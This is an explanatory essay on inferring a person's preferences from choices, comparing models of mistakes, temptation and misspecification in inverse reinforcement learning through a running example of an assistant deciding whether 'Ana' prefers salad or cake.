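A model that fits everything scores 0, and one that does no better than the baseline scores 1. If the baseline in the square example predicts cake on half of all evenings, its average error is about 0.38. The theory that Ana takes cake more often after work fits half of the data sets exactly and misses the others by varying distances, so its average error is about 0.12. Its restrictiveness is therefore about 0.3, compared with 0.02 for the checkerboard.

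Ruling out a lot is no use if the theory rules out what people really do. In an interview with Simply Charly, an educational website, Grünbaum objected that Popper's criterion would make it scientific to claim that the moon is made of green cheese, since that claim is easy to refute. Fudenberg and colleagues deal with this by adding a measure of fit to real data:

completeness = (baseline's error − model's error) / (baseline's error − lowest achievable error)

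The lowest achievable error is the error that remains after predicting the average answer for each situation, and it is above zero because people differ. A model has a completeness of 0 if it does no better than the baseline and 1 if it reaches the lowest achievable error. A high score on both measures is the best sign, because the model then fits real people much better than it fits invented ones.

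### Why prospect theory fits so well

Fudenberg and colleagues used 179 people's valuations of 25 lotteries, each with two possible prizes. They compared a version of prospect theory to disappointment aversion, a theory in which people particularly dislike outcomes worse than what the lottery was worth to them. The baseline valued each lottery at its average payout. In each of 1,000 made-up data sets, the value of a lottery had to lie between its two prizes, and a plainly better lottery had to have a higher value.

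| Model | Parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.27 | 0.47 |

Prospect theory fits the real data very well, but it also removes about 72% of the baseline's error on made-up data, so much of its success comes from being able to fit nearly any sensible set of answers. Disappointment aversion fits the real data worse than the made-up data, removing only 27% of the error on the real data and about 53% on the made-up data.

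The two scores also show which parameters are worth including. Two of prospect theory's parameters describe how people weight probabilities. One controls how strongly they overweight small probabilities relative to large ones, and adding it improves the fit considerably while reducing restrictiveness modestly. The other raises or lowers all the weights together. Adding it to a version that already has the model's other two parameters cuts restrictiveness from 0.51 to 0.28 and improves the fit only slightly.

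Counting parameters would not have revealed this, or how strict the noisy-choice rule can be. Fudenberg and colleagues applied the rule to 466 games with known payoffs, assuming that each player expects the opponent to choose at random. This model, whose one parameter is β, scored 0.97 on restrictiveness and 0.73 on completeness. Noise of unrestricted shape could have matched any choice frequencies in a single game, so the strictness comes from fixing the shape of the noise and knowing the payoffs, and Ana's assistant does not know the payoffs.

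The choice of questions makes a large difference too. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on lotteries with three possible prizes and 0.83 on lotteries with six. A researcher who wants to give the theory a chance to fail should use lotteries with more possible prizes.

### What the made-up data should look like

In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026) extend the measure to models that apply to infinitely many situations. Instead of 25 separate numbers, they draw random smooth curves, each a complete made-up rule for valuing lotteries. Over all lotteries with two prizes, prospect theory's restrictiveness is 0.56, twice the earlier figure, and disappointment aversion's is 0.67.

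The extension also covers structural models, which describe how people's wants and circumstances combine to produce the choices researchers see. A planner and a reward function together form such a model. Fudenberg and colleagues tested three structural models of how shoppers choose between 24 breakfast cereals in 94 markets. All three use the noisy-choice rule or a close relative of it. The simplest scored 0.15 on restrictiveness, and the other two were more flexible, each scoring 0.11. One of those two, mixed logit, lets tastes vary between shoppers. In theory it can imitate almost any population of shoppers who each choose what they like best, but with the assumptions researchers usually make, it was about as flexible as the other.

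Prices complicate matters because a shop may charge more for a cereal that people already want. Economists deal with this by using instruments, factors that affect the price but are assumed to have no connection with unobserved demand. Requiring the models to respect this assumption, which comes from outside the choice data, made them much easier to refute, raising their restrictiveness to between 0.68 and 0.76. They also fit the data somewhat less well, with completeness falling from about 0.40 to between 0.30 and 0.34.

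The noisy-choice rule scored 0.97 for games and 0.15 for cereals, and much of the difference probably comes from the made-up data. For the games, Fudenberg and colleagues allowed almost any pattern of play. For the cereals, they made up shoppers by loosening parts of the mixed logit model, so the shoppers already resembled the models being tested. When they loosened only the part that describes differences between individuals, all three models scored 0.002. Scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same made-up data.

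The measure of error also matters. If researchers count only whether each yes-or-no prediction is right, and the number of possible situations is unlimited, every model with a finite VC dimension gets a restrictiveness of 1, so the score can't be used to compare them. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure of error that is meaningful for the problem they are studying.

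I would add a worry about what counts as a restriction.

A model can score highly by excluding behaviour that nobody would have expected, so the background constraints in the first step are important.

### Scoring five models of Ana

The same procedure works for a planner and a reward function. Suppose over many months Ana takes cake on 85% of evenings after work and 75% on her days off. The baseline again predicts 50% for both. The made-up Anas can have any pair of shares, all equally likely, and the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual shares.

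Suppose a model has to predict the same share for both kinds of evening, and a made-up Ana takes cake on 20% of evenings after work and 60% of evenings on days off. The model's best prediction is 40% for both, which gives an error of 0.04, compared with 0.05 for the baseline. Across all the made-up Anas, the model's error averages 1/24 and the baseline's averages 1/12, so the model's restrictiveness is 0.5.

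The table applies this to five models, all of which use the noisy-choice rule. In each model, β can take any value of zero or more, and the gap between the dishes can take any value.

| Model | Shares of cake it can fit | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad-lover with noise only | Equal, and at most 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cake-lover with noise only | Equal, and at least 50% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
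| Salad-lover with a constant temptation that always outweighs the preference | Equal, and at least 50% | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Salad-lover with a constant temptation of any strength | Equal | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Salad-lover whose temptation differs between workdays and days off | Any | 0 | 1 |

The model with a changing temptation fits Ana perfectly, but it would fit anyone perfectly, so its fit is no evidence that it describes her. A designer who saw only its forecasts of her average behaviour might well have picked it. The model in which Ana loves salad and deviates only through noise has low completeness, and this is informative because the model could have fitted her well or badly.

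More varied data would widen the gap between the models. Suppose the assistant distinguished ten kinds of evening instead of two. If temptation could have any strength but had to be equally strong on all ten, the model's restrictiveness would rise from 0.50 to 0.90. If its strength could differ freely between them, restrictiveness would stay at 0. So a designer can allow for temptation and still have a testable model, provided that the strength of the temptation can't change to suit each new observation.

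### Which part of the model failed?

Two rows of the table have identical scores but opposite preferences. The cake-lover with noise only and the salad-lover with an overwhelming temptation can fit the same shares of cake. Restrictiveness, completeness, VC dimension and Selten's area all depend only on what a model can fit, so the assistant can't use them to tell the two apart, however much data it collects.

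A failed prediction doesn't settle the matter either. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines that a radio telescope records planets in positions that contradict the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up either the theory of gravity or the theory of radio optics they used to work out the positions, because the observation shows only that the two theories can't both be right.

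Ana's assistant also tests a claim about what she wants together with a claim about how she chooses. Suppose she switches to salad for a month. This refutes the model in which she prefers salad but gives in to overwhelming temptation. But people would give up only the claim about temptation and keep the claim that she prefers salad.

Popper asked what would refute psychoanalysis itself, not just an analyst's diagnosis of one patient. Ana's case presents the opposite problem, because her dinners can refute the assistant's general model of how she chooses without refuting its diagnosis of her. To test the diagnosis, the assistant needs evidence about her preference that doesn't also depend on temptation.

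## What evidence separates a mistake from a preference?

It takes several kinds of evidence to separate a mistake from a preference, and they can do so only if somebody decides in advance what would count against the original claim. A salad-lover who gives in to temptation and a cake-lover could both eat the dinners Ana eats, so the assistant needs evidence from situations in which the two would probably behave differently.

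### Routes past a donut shop

What people do before they reach a temptation can reveal more than what they do when they get there. Evans and colleagues, whose model inferred a liking for a vegetarian cafe from three lunch trips, distinguish two kinds of people with present bias. Naive people expect to go on feeling as they do now, whereas sophisticated people correctly predict that they will change their minds. In both cases, a reward that is d steps away counts for

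value now = reward / (1 + k × d)

where k sets how steeply the value falls with delay. Suppose k is 1, each step takes a minute, a donut is worth 4 and a meal at the cafe is worth 9. The direct road reaches the donut shop after three minutes and the cafe after five. A back road avoids the shop but takes seven minutes.

| | Value at the start | Value at the door of the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Donut | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |
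| Cafe by the direct road | 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 | 9 ÷ 3 = 3 |
| Cafe by the back road | 9 ÷ 8 = 1.13 | |

A naive walker sets off for the cafe along the direct road, but reaches a donut shop on the way and goes in. A sophisticated walker foresees that the direct road would end in a donut, which is worth 1 at the start, so the back road is better. The published version also has a donut shop closer to the start. Someone who simply wanted a donut would have gone there, so the naive walker's route is inefficient whether they prefer the cafe or a donut.

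Evans and colleagues showed these two routes to 120 people who had already seen the walker go straight to the cafe on two earlier trips. These people gave their highest ratings to the explanations that the naive walker had given in to temptation and the sophisticated one had avoided it. Another 71 people saw one of the routes without seeing the earlier trips or being told what the walker knew. They more often thought that the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, had expected a closed noodle shop to be open, or just preferred the further donut shop. The model also rated these explanations above temptation. People were therefore more likely to see temptation in the route when they already had evidence of what the walker wanted.

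The assistant could look at what Ana orders a week ahead. If cake tempts her only when it is close, she should order salad, whether she is naive or sophisticated, while someone who prefers cake would have no reason to avoid it. Ordering cake would therefore be good evidence against the claim that she prefers salad. Ordering salad would be weaker evidence for the claim, since she may only be guarding against a day when she doesn't want cake. A defender of the claim could still say that cake tempts her a week ahead too, but would have to give up the idea that it tempts her only when it is close.

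### Errors in tasks with an agreed goal

If everyone agrees on what a person is trying to do, an observer can measure the person's errors directly and then use them to interpret choices where the goal is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some were rational, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or present-biased, either aware of that bias or unaware of it. They simulated each type with and without random noise.

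One method trained a neural network on 7,000 examples of behaviour with known rewards to learn how the person turned rewards into moves. It then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 further examples. Another method, given no rewards, started with a network trained to imitate perfectly rational people, then adjusted its model of the person's planning and its estimates of the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by finding the best plan for the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the maximum true reward it earned. The table averages their results over the six types of person.

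| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes perfect rationality | 96% | 48% |
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns errors from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from rationality and then adjusts | 87% | 86% |

On average, the networks that learned people's errors did better than those that assumed a fixed model. But Shah and colleagues concluded that neural networks lose far more by planning imprecisely than they gain by learning the biases. This holds only for people who act without noise, for whom an exact planner did best even though it ignored their biases. The exact planner did very badly when people's actions were noisy.

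Shah and colleagues also ran the last method without starting from the assumption that the person is rational. When they moved the walls of the grid, this version correctly predicted 72% of a perfectly rational person's moves, compared with 62% and 64% for the two learning methods in the table. Yet planning for the rewards it had inferred earned less than 3% of the maximum. An engineer who picked the method with the best predictions would therefore have picked one of the worst at inferring what the person wanted.

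The approach assumes that people make the same kinds of error in both sets of tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different activities, and they did not test it on real people. If Ana almost always picks the cheaper of two identical jars, carelessness is a poor explanation for her choices of cake. The defender can still reply that her error with cakes comes from temptation, which the jars don't test.

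### Letting people reconsider

A more direct method is to show people their own choices and ask whether they want to change them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, began by asking 110 people, mainly students, whether they wanted each of six principles applied to choose between lotteries for them. Their answers could affect what they earned. About 85% accepted each principle, but only about 10% accepted its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to catch people who would agree to anything.

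The participants then chose between lotteries themselves. Those who had accepted a principle broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not accepted it. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a principle they had accepted, and could change the choices, drop the principle, do both or change nothing.

| Principle | Changed their choices to fit | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
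|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an option you didn't choose should not change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing both options with the same third lottery should not change your choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose a lottery that gives better chances of winning more | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six principles | 47% | 13% | 37% |
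| The opposites of the six principles | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards. The unresolved conflicts are harder to interpret. Participants left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last, which may mean they grew tired, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Some people may also change their choices to fit any rule they see. In an online version with 500 participants, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only the principle about mixing. Participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite equally often. So for that principle, the revisions are not evidence that the original choices were mistakes.

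In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one principle at a time. They found that people revised their choices to fit a principle reliably more often than to fit its opposite for only the top two principles in the table. They confirmed the result for the first of these with 451 new participants, though the effect was smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise when they have broken the more complicated principles, even when given an explanation. A defender of those principles could use this suggestion to dismiss anyone who declines to revise their choices.

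Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also combined endorsement, choice and revision, but chose lotteries that people might have a reason to get "wrong". In this example, a random draw decides which column pays out:

| Chance of this column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

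Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30, but the first has a 42% chance of paying €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is better by the principle about winning more. But someone who picks the first may end up with nothing and see that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might sensibly pick the second.

Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite principles, in case the contrast made the ordinary ones look more attractive. They also let people revisit all the choices related to each principle, including those that raised no conflict. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up following and endorsing the principle, and as intentional if the person ended up doing neither. Nearly 70% of the clear cases were intentional. They could classify only about half of the participants. Of these, 24% never broke a principle, 24% broke one by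 mistake and 52% broke at least one intentionally.

So whether most violations look like mistakes depends on which lotteries people see and how they can revise their choices. It can also depend on the arguments they hear. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the Allais paradox and then an argument against whichever answer they had given. Some people changed their minds about what was rational, but violations remained common.

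In a later replication, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money. At first, 60 broke the principle and 87 followed it. After each person heard the argument against their own choice, 32 of the 60 started following the principle and 33 of the 87 stopped, leaving 61 who broke it. If people had heard only the argument for the principle, 32 of them would have seemed to correct a mistake, and no one would have seen the 33 switches in the other direction. Ana's assistant would bias its evidence in the same way if it asked her to reconsider when she chose cake but never when she chose salad.

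### Supplying missing information

Some mistakes come from not knowing the facts, and an experimenter can test for them by supplying the facts and seeing whether people choose differently. In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015), Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky asked people to choose between an efficient lightbulb and traditional ones at a range of prices. They then told some participants how much the bulbs cost to run and how long they last, and asked everyone to choose again. The informed participants became willing to pay about $2 more for the efficient bulb on average. Many still preferred the traditional bulbs, and in a separate experiment in shops the information had no clear effect. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that these mistakes could justify a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs but not a ban on traditional ones.

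The experiment measures the change as an amount of money, so it indicates both whether there was a mistake and how large it was. This works only if the information corrects people's beliefs without also pressing them to give the approved answer. If Ana switches to salad after reading about sugar, she may have learned something, or she may feel that the assistant is judging her. If she reads it and still takes the cake, the defender can say that she wasn't paying attention. The assistant could check by asking her a few questions about what she read, as long as it decided beforehand which answers would show that she understood.

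### Paying to lose an option

A person who wants salad but expects to give in to cake has a reason to ask the assistant not to offer cake. Someone who can't predict their mood would rather keep the option open. A request to remove an option, especially when people give something up to have it removed, is therefore some of the best evidence that they see their own later choices as a problem.

In the grocery experiment in Chicago and Los Angeles, about half of the customers accepted an offer to commit to their advance orders. Those who changed their orders more were less likely to accept, and may not have realised how much they would change them. A defender can therefore use either response as support, by saying that Ana accepted because she knows she is tempted or refused because she doesn't know it.

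People also accept such offers for other reasons. In an experiment with 1,248 gym members, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered some contracts that rewarded going often and others that rewarded going rarely. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They are unlikely to have needed help with both, so many of them were probably confused or reluctant to say no. Offering only to hide the cake would not detect this, so the assistant could also offer to hide the salad and see whether the user accepts both.

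### Looking inside the chooser

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can distinguish between two people who act identically. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with two kings in her hand, and another king and two tens on the table. She can lose only if her opponent, Bob, holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She matches his bet instead of folding.

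A card player who matches Bob's bet may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites, but each leads her to match the bet. If she were a computer program, an investigator could tell which goal she had by reading the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and match the bet if it was above a half. The other would estimate that chance from Bob's behaviour and match the bet if it was below a half.

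This works only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. The investigator could check by changing the cards and seeing whether the number rises with a stronger hand. A defender could still insist that the player wanted Bob to win and that the code has its comparison of the number with one half backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that with a human player we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that we would already be relying on many assumptions about what people want.

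A brain scan doesn't show what a signal represents. If a scan found a signal in Ana's brain that grew stronger when she saw salad, someone would still have to decide whether it represented liking, hunger or guilt.

### A fair test of "Ana prefers salad"

The assistant's designers can rule out most of these excuses by writing down their model of Ana's errors before collecting new evidence. Suppose they measure how often she makes mistakes in tasks with an agreed goal, such as picking the cheaper of two identical jars, and get 12%. They then state that temptation affects her only when she could eat the cake within the hour, and that otherwise she chooses the dish she likes less 12% of the time. They also list the results that would count against the claim.

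| Test | What a tempted salad-lover should do | What would count against "she prefers salad" | Excuse ruled out in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dinner orders, each placed a week ahead and just after lunch | Mostly order salad | At least seven orders for cake | Cake tempts her a week ahead too |
| Separate offers to hide cake and to hide salad after work, each for €1 | Accept the offer to hide cake, or neither | Accepting only the offer to hide salad | She didn't understand the offer, if she described it correctly beforehand |
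| A review of last month's cakes and salads, with the same facts about each | Wish that more of the cakes had been salads | Wishing that more of the salads had been cakes | She had forgotten what the dishes were like |

The advance orders are the most powerful test. A cake-lover who slips 12% of the time would order at least seven cakes about 98% of the time, while a tempted salad-lover would do so about three times in 100,000. Even two cake orders would lower the assistant's confidence that she prefers salad, from 83% after her dinners to 40% after the first order and 8% after the second.

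This works only because the designers fixed the error model first. If they could decide afterwards that temptation also affects orders placed a week ahead, the belief could stay at 83% whatever she ordered.

The test still makes the normative assumption that Ana's choices reveal her preferences better when the cake is a week away than when it is in front of her. Some economists would reject that assumption. But it is explicit, so anyone can dispute it, and evidence could now show that the claim about salad is false.

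Suppose Ana orders eight cakes, and the designers then learn that her sister, who loves cake, was staying with her. The assistant should still count those orders against the claim. But the designers can add the sister to the error model, write down what they expect Ana to order when she is eating alone, and then collect ten new orders.

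## Does a stricter model of the person solve the problem?

A stricter model of how Ana makes mistakes solves the problem only if it is close to the truth. A stricter model stops her assistant from explaining away whatever she does, so her choices can change its estimate of what she wants. But if the model is wrong, more data will make the assistant more certain of a wrong answer, and may never show that the model is wrong.

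### A perfect fit to the wrong preference

Suppose Ana really is a tempted salad-lover. She values salad 1 point more than cake, but temptation adds 2.39 points to cake when the cake is in front of her, so she takes it on 80% of evenings. Her assistant uses the noisy-choice rule with β fixed at 1 and ignores temptation. It estimates that she values cake 1.39 points more than salad, which reproduces her 80% exactly. After 1,000 evenings, its 95% confidence interval for cake's lead runs from 1.23 to 1.54, although the true value is −1.

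Ana then joins a meal-kit service and has to choose her dishes a week ahead, when cake doesn't tempt her. The assistant still predicts that she will choose cake 80% of the time, but she chooses it only 27% of the time. If the assistant fills in the order for her, it will pick cake every week and may never get evidence that its prediction is wrong.

A looser model would avoid this mistake, but the assistant would learn less from it. The table shows what choosing cake 80% of the time implies under different assumptions about temptation, with β still at 1.

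| Assumed strength of temptation | Cake's lead over salad | Which dish does she prefer? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | Cake |
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.39 to 1.39 | Cake |
| Between 0 and 3 | −1.61 to 1.39 | Could be either |
| No upper limit | 1.39 or less | Could be either |
| Exactly 2.39 | −1 | Salad |

Each extra point of possible temptation widens the range by a point. A narrow range is more useful but more likely to leave out the truth, as the ranges in the first two rows do. Her dinners fit every row equally well, so the assistant can't use them to decide how strict its model should be.

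### Which errors do little harm?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which wrong models still lead to the right preferences. They call an assumed model robust to a particular error if a learner using it always infers a reward function close enough to the true one, even though people behave according to a different model. Their weaker standard for "close enough" is that the two reward functions have the same best policies, and their stronger standard is that they rank all policies in the same order.

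A model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no errors under either standard. The noisy-choice rule tolerates only a wrong β under the stronger standard. Under the weaker one, it also tolerates any pattern of errors in which people take every action at least occasionally but take the best ones most often.

The noisy-choice rule identifies Ana's favourite dish as long as she takes it more often than the other, whatever causes her errors. Salad leads by 1 point, so the rule would still identify it if the temptation were less than 1. At 2.39, she takes the worse dish more often and the rule gets her favourite wrong.

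The definition also requires that the assumed model can fit any behaviour the true model produces. Oddly, this means a model fails the test if the data could show that it is wrong. Skalse and Abate include the requirement because they make no assumption about how a learner responds to data that its model rules out. Such data would be useful to Ana's assistant because it would show that the assistant's model is wrong.

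With any of the standard models, the inferred reward function can be wrong if the model uses the wrong discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate's later work shows that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, though they had at first presumed it would give one.

### How a nearly correct discount factor can reverse a preference

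Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

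Their proof relies on potential shaping, which moves reward between earlier and later steps without changing behaviour. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to take a two-month evening course, and staying at home is worth 0. She signs up 62% of the time, so if β is 1, the course is worth 0.5 points more than staying at home. The assistant assumes a monthly discount factor of 0.9, but Ana's is 0.95.

| | Reward this month | Reward next month | Value if the factor is 0.9 | Value if the factor is 0.95 |
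|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard work, then satisfaction | −8.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Fun, then exhaustion | 18.5 | −20 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Both reward functions fit her behaviour perfectly under the assumed discount factor. If the assistant chooses the second and someone later corrects the factor, it will advise her to stay at home. An even smaller error in the factor could have the same effect if the two rewards were larger.

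The same thing happens when the account of what actions lead to is wrong. Skalse and Abate describe someone moving around a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight or diagonally up or down. One reward function could give 1 for any step to the right, and another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for going diagonally right. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both, but on firm ground the best moves under each are in opposite directions.

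These are worst cases, and one troublesome pair of reward functions is enough to defeat the guarantee. Ruling out implausible rewards can help. If the assistant knew that each month of the course was worth between -10 and 10 points, an error of 0.05 in the discount factor could change the course's value by at most half a point, which is too little to reverse the advice. Skalse and Abate mention such restrictions as a possible remedy, but warn that the true reward function has to satisfy them.

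*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that models of human behaviour will always contain errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. It also cites a finding by Freedman and colleagues that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, if the shop had sold out of salad on the eight evenings when Ana ate cake, her choices on those evenings would not show whether she prefers cake to salad.

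### Why small errors often stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a worst case. For actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but gives extra weight to tiny intervals around the actions the learner happened to see. The squared error in the inferred reward then exceeds half of its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the bias has to match the data so exactly.

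They then prove a bound for better-behaved models:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

The divergence measures how badly the assumed model, given the true reward function, predicts what the person does. The number c measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward moves away from the best-fitting value. With plenty of data, the inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one. If the assumed model is nearly right, the true reward also fits almost as well as possible, so it can't be far from the inferred one.

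The condition behind c is called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that once a rise in some reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which going up is the best move when a reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the condition holds. They also object to the assumption that a single reward function fits best, which is false in most real cases.

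Hong and colleagues also measure error differently from Skalse and Abate. In Ana's case, with β known to be 1, the error in cake's estimated lead equals the strength of the temptation. A temptation of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 0.1, which Hong and colleagues would count as a small error. But if salad leads by only 0.05, the same shift reverses her estimated ranking, which Skalse and Abate count as the largest possible error. For a single dinner, Hong and colleagues' measure seems the better guide to harm, since the wrong dish would be only 0.05 points worse for her. For the evening course, large rewards in different months can nearly cancel out, so a small change in how the assistant weighs them can matter much more.

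Hong and colleagues tested their bound on simulated people who crossed small grids containing lava. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others discounted the future too steeply. The error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the model. The researchers also collected games of Lunar Lander from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, and a learner then had to infer the pad's position from the program's play. The more closely the learner's model resembled the program, the smaller the learner's error.

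The results are encouraging but narrow. Each task had only one unknown number, and the experimenters improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' behaviour. No such copy exists for the choices Ana would make in new circumstances.

### When mistakes are informative

If a learner knows exactly how someone goes wrong, the person's mistakes can help it infer their preferences. A perfectly rational Ana would always take the dish she prefers, so her choices would show which dish she likes better but not by how much. If her choices are noisy and the assistant knows β, how often she takes each dish also shows how much more she likes one than the other.

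Systematic biases can also help reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes drivers about to merge into another lane. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed begins to overtake on the right, which reveals the preference.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight types of irrationality in 20 randomly generated environments. They used simulated people because testing with real people would have required already knowing their true reward functions. For seven of the eight types, a learner with the correct model of the bias inferred rewards better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, at least at some strength of the bias. Excessive optimism gave the best results. However, Chan and colleagues compared the most helpful strength of each bias, so the results don't show that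 the biases people actually have are helpful.

By contrast, a learner that wrongly treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its starting beliefs. A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise. So designers may gain a lot from identifying the kind of error, even if they can't measure it precisely.

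*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* also credits Laidlaw and Russell (2021) with showing that observing people who are uncertain about outcomes can improve reward inference. For example, everyone takes an umbrella when rain is certain, so that choice reveals little about their preferences. If someone starts taking one when the chance of rain reaches 20%, they apparently consider getting wet four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. This inference assumes the observer knows how likely the person thought rain was.

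Noise is also informative when people are still learning what they like. The same work models a person who chooses noisily and whose estimates of the options' values gradually approach the true values. An observer who knows β and the sum of the rewards can recover every reward from how often the person takes each option.

### Predictions that don't depend on the preference

An assistant may not need to know the true reward function to predict how someone would respond to a change. Economists call such predictions counterfactuals. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues and by van der Laan and colleagues showing that data can determine some counterfactuals without determining the rewards.

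Ana's trip to the bakery shows why. She may dislike the walk and love the cake, or she may enjoy the walk and hate leaving the bakery empty-handed. If the bakery cuts its prices by an amount worth 1 point to her, both accounts value the outing at 3 with cake and −1 without it, so they predict the same behaviour. If the bakery closes, they make different predictions, because the walk alone is worth −1 on the first account and +1 on the second. In general, two reward functions that differ only by a potential still make identical predictions when the same known amount is added to both, but their predictions may differ when the consequences of actions change.

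The assistant can predict her choices well and still not know what would be good for her. Suppose it charges her a fee worth 1 point for each cake and returns the money as a fixed monthly sum. The noisy-choice rule predicts that cake will fall from 80% of evenings to 60%, whether she is a cake-lover or a tempted salad-lover. But the fee would leave a cake-lover 0.28 points an evening worse off and a salad-lover 0.20 points better off, so the assistant would not know whether to introduce it.

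Uncertainty about beliefs causes a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who knows what an AI system is trying to achieve but not how it thinks the world works. In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. Treatment B works for 60% of patients and treatment A for 40%. B works for all of the 40% of patients who have healthy blood pressure, and A works for half of them.

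Now suppose that every patient also takes a drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. One set of beliefs that fits all the data implies that B will work for 80% of them and A for 20%. Another implies that B will work for 40% and A for 80%, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action under every compatible set of beliefs. In this example, suppose that in the healthy group B still always worked and A still worked half the time, but that this group made up more than two-thirds of patients. The observer could then be sure that the system wouldn't choose A once every patient took the drug. The result assumes that the system knows how its actions work in familiar conditions and chooses the one it considers best. With people, the observer would also have to allow for mistakes.

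### Acting without settling on one preference

A designer who doesn't trust any single model of Ana can keep every preference that fits her behaviour and look for an action that is acceptable under all of them. Suppose temptation adds between 0 and 3 points to cake, so that Ana's preference lies between cake by 1.39 points and salad by 1.61. The table shows her average loss per evening at these two extremes, compared with always eating the dish she prefers.

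| What the assistant does | Loss if cake leads by 1.39 | Loss if salad leads by 1.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Serves cake every evening | 0 | 1.61 |
| Serves salad every evening | 1.39 | 0 |
| Serves salad on 54% of evenings | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lets her choose | 0.28 | 1.29 |

Mixing the dishes gives the best guarantee, although it is never the best plan for the real Ana. A third dish at most half a point worse than her favourite in either case would be better still. Skalse and Abate likewise suggest planning methods that account for the possibility that the reward function is wrong.

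This caution depends heavily on which preferences the designer includes. If the designer sets no upper limit on temptation, salad could be better for her by any amount, so only serving salad every evening limits the possible loss. This holds even if she ate cake on 99 evenings out of 100. A designer who tried to be as open-minded as possible would therefore build an assistant that always overruled her. To avoid this, someone has to set a limit on temptation, which can't be worked out from her dinners alone.

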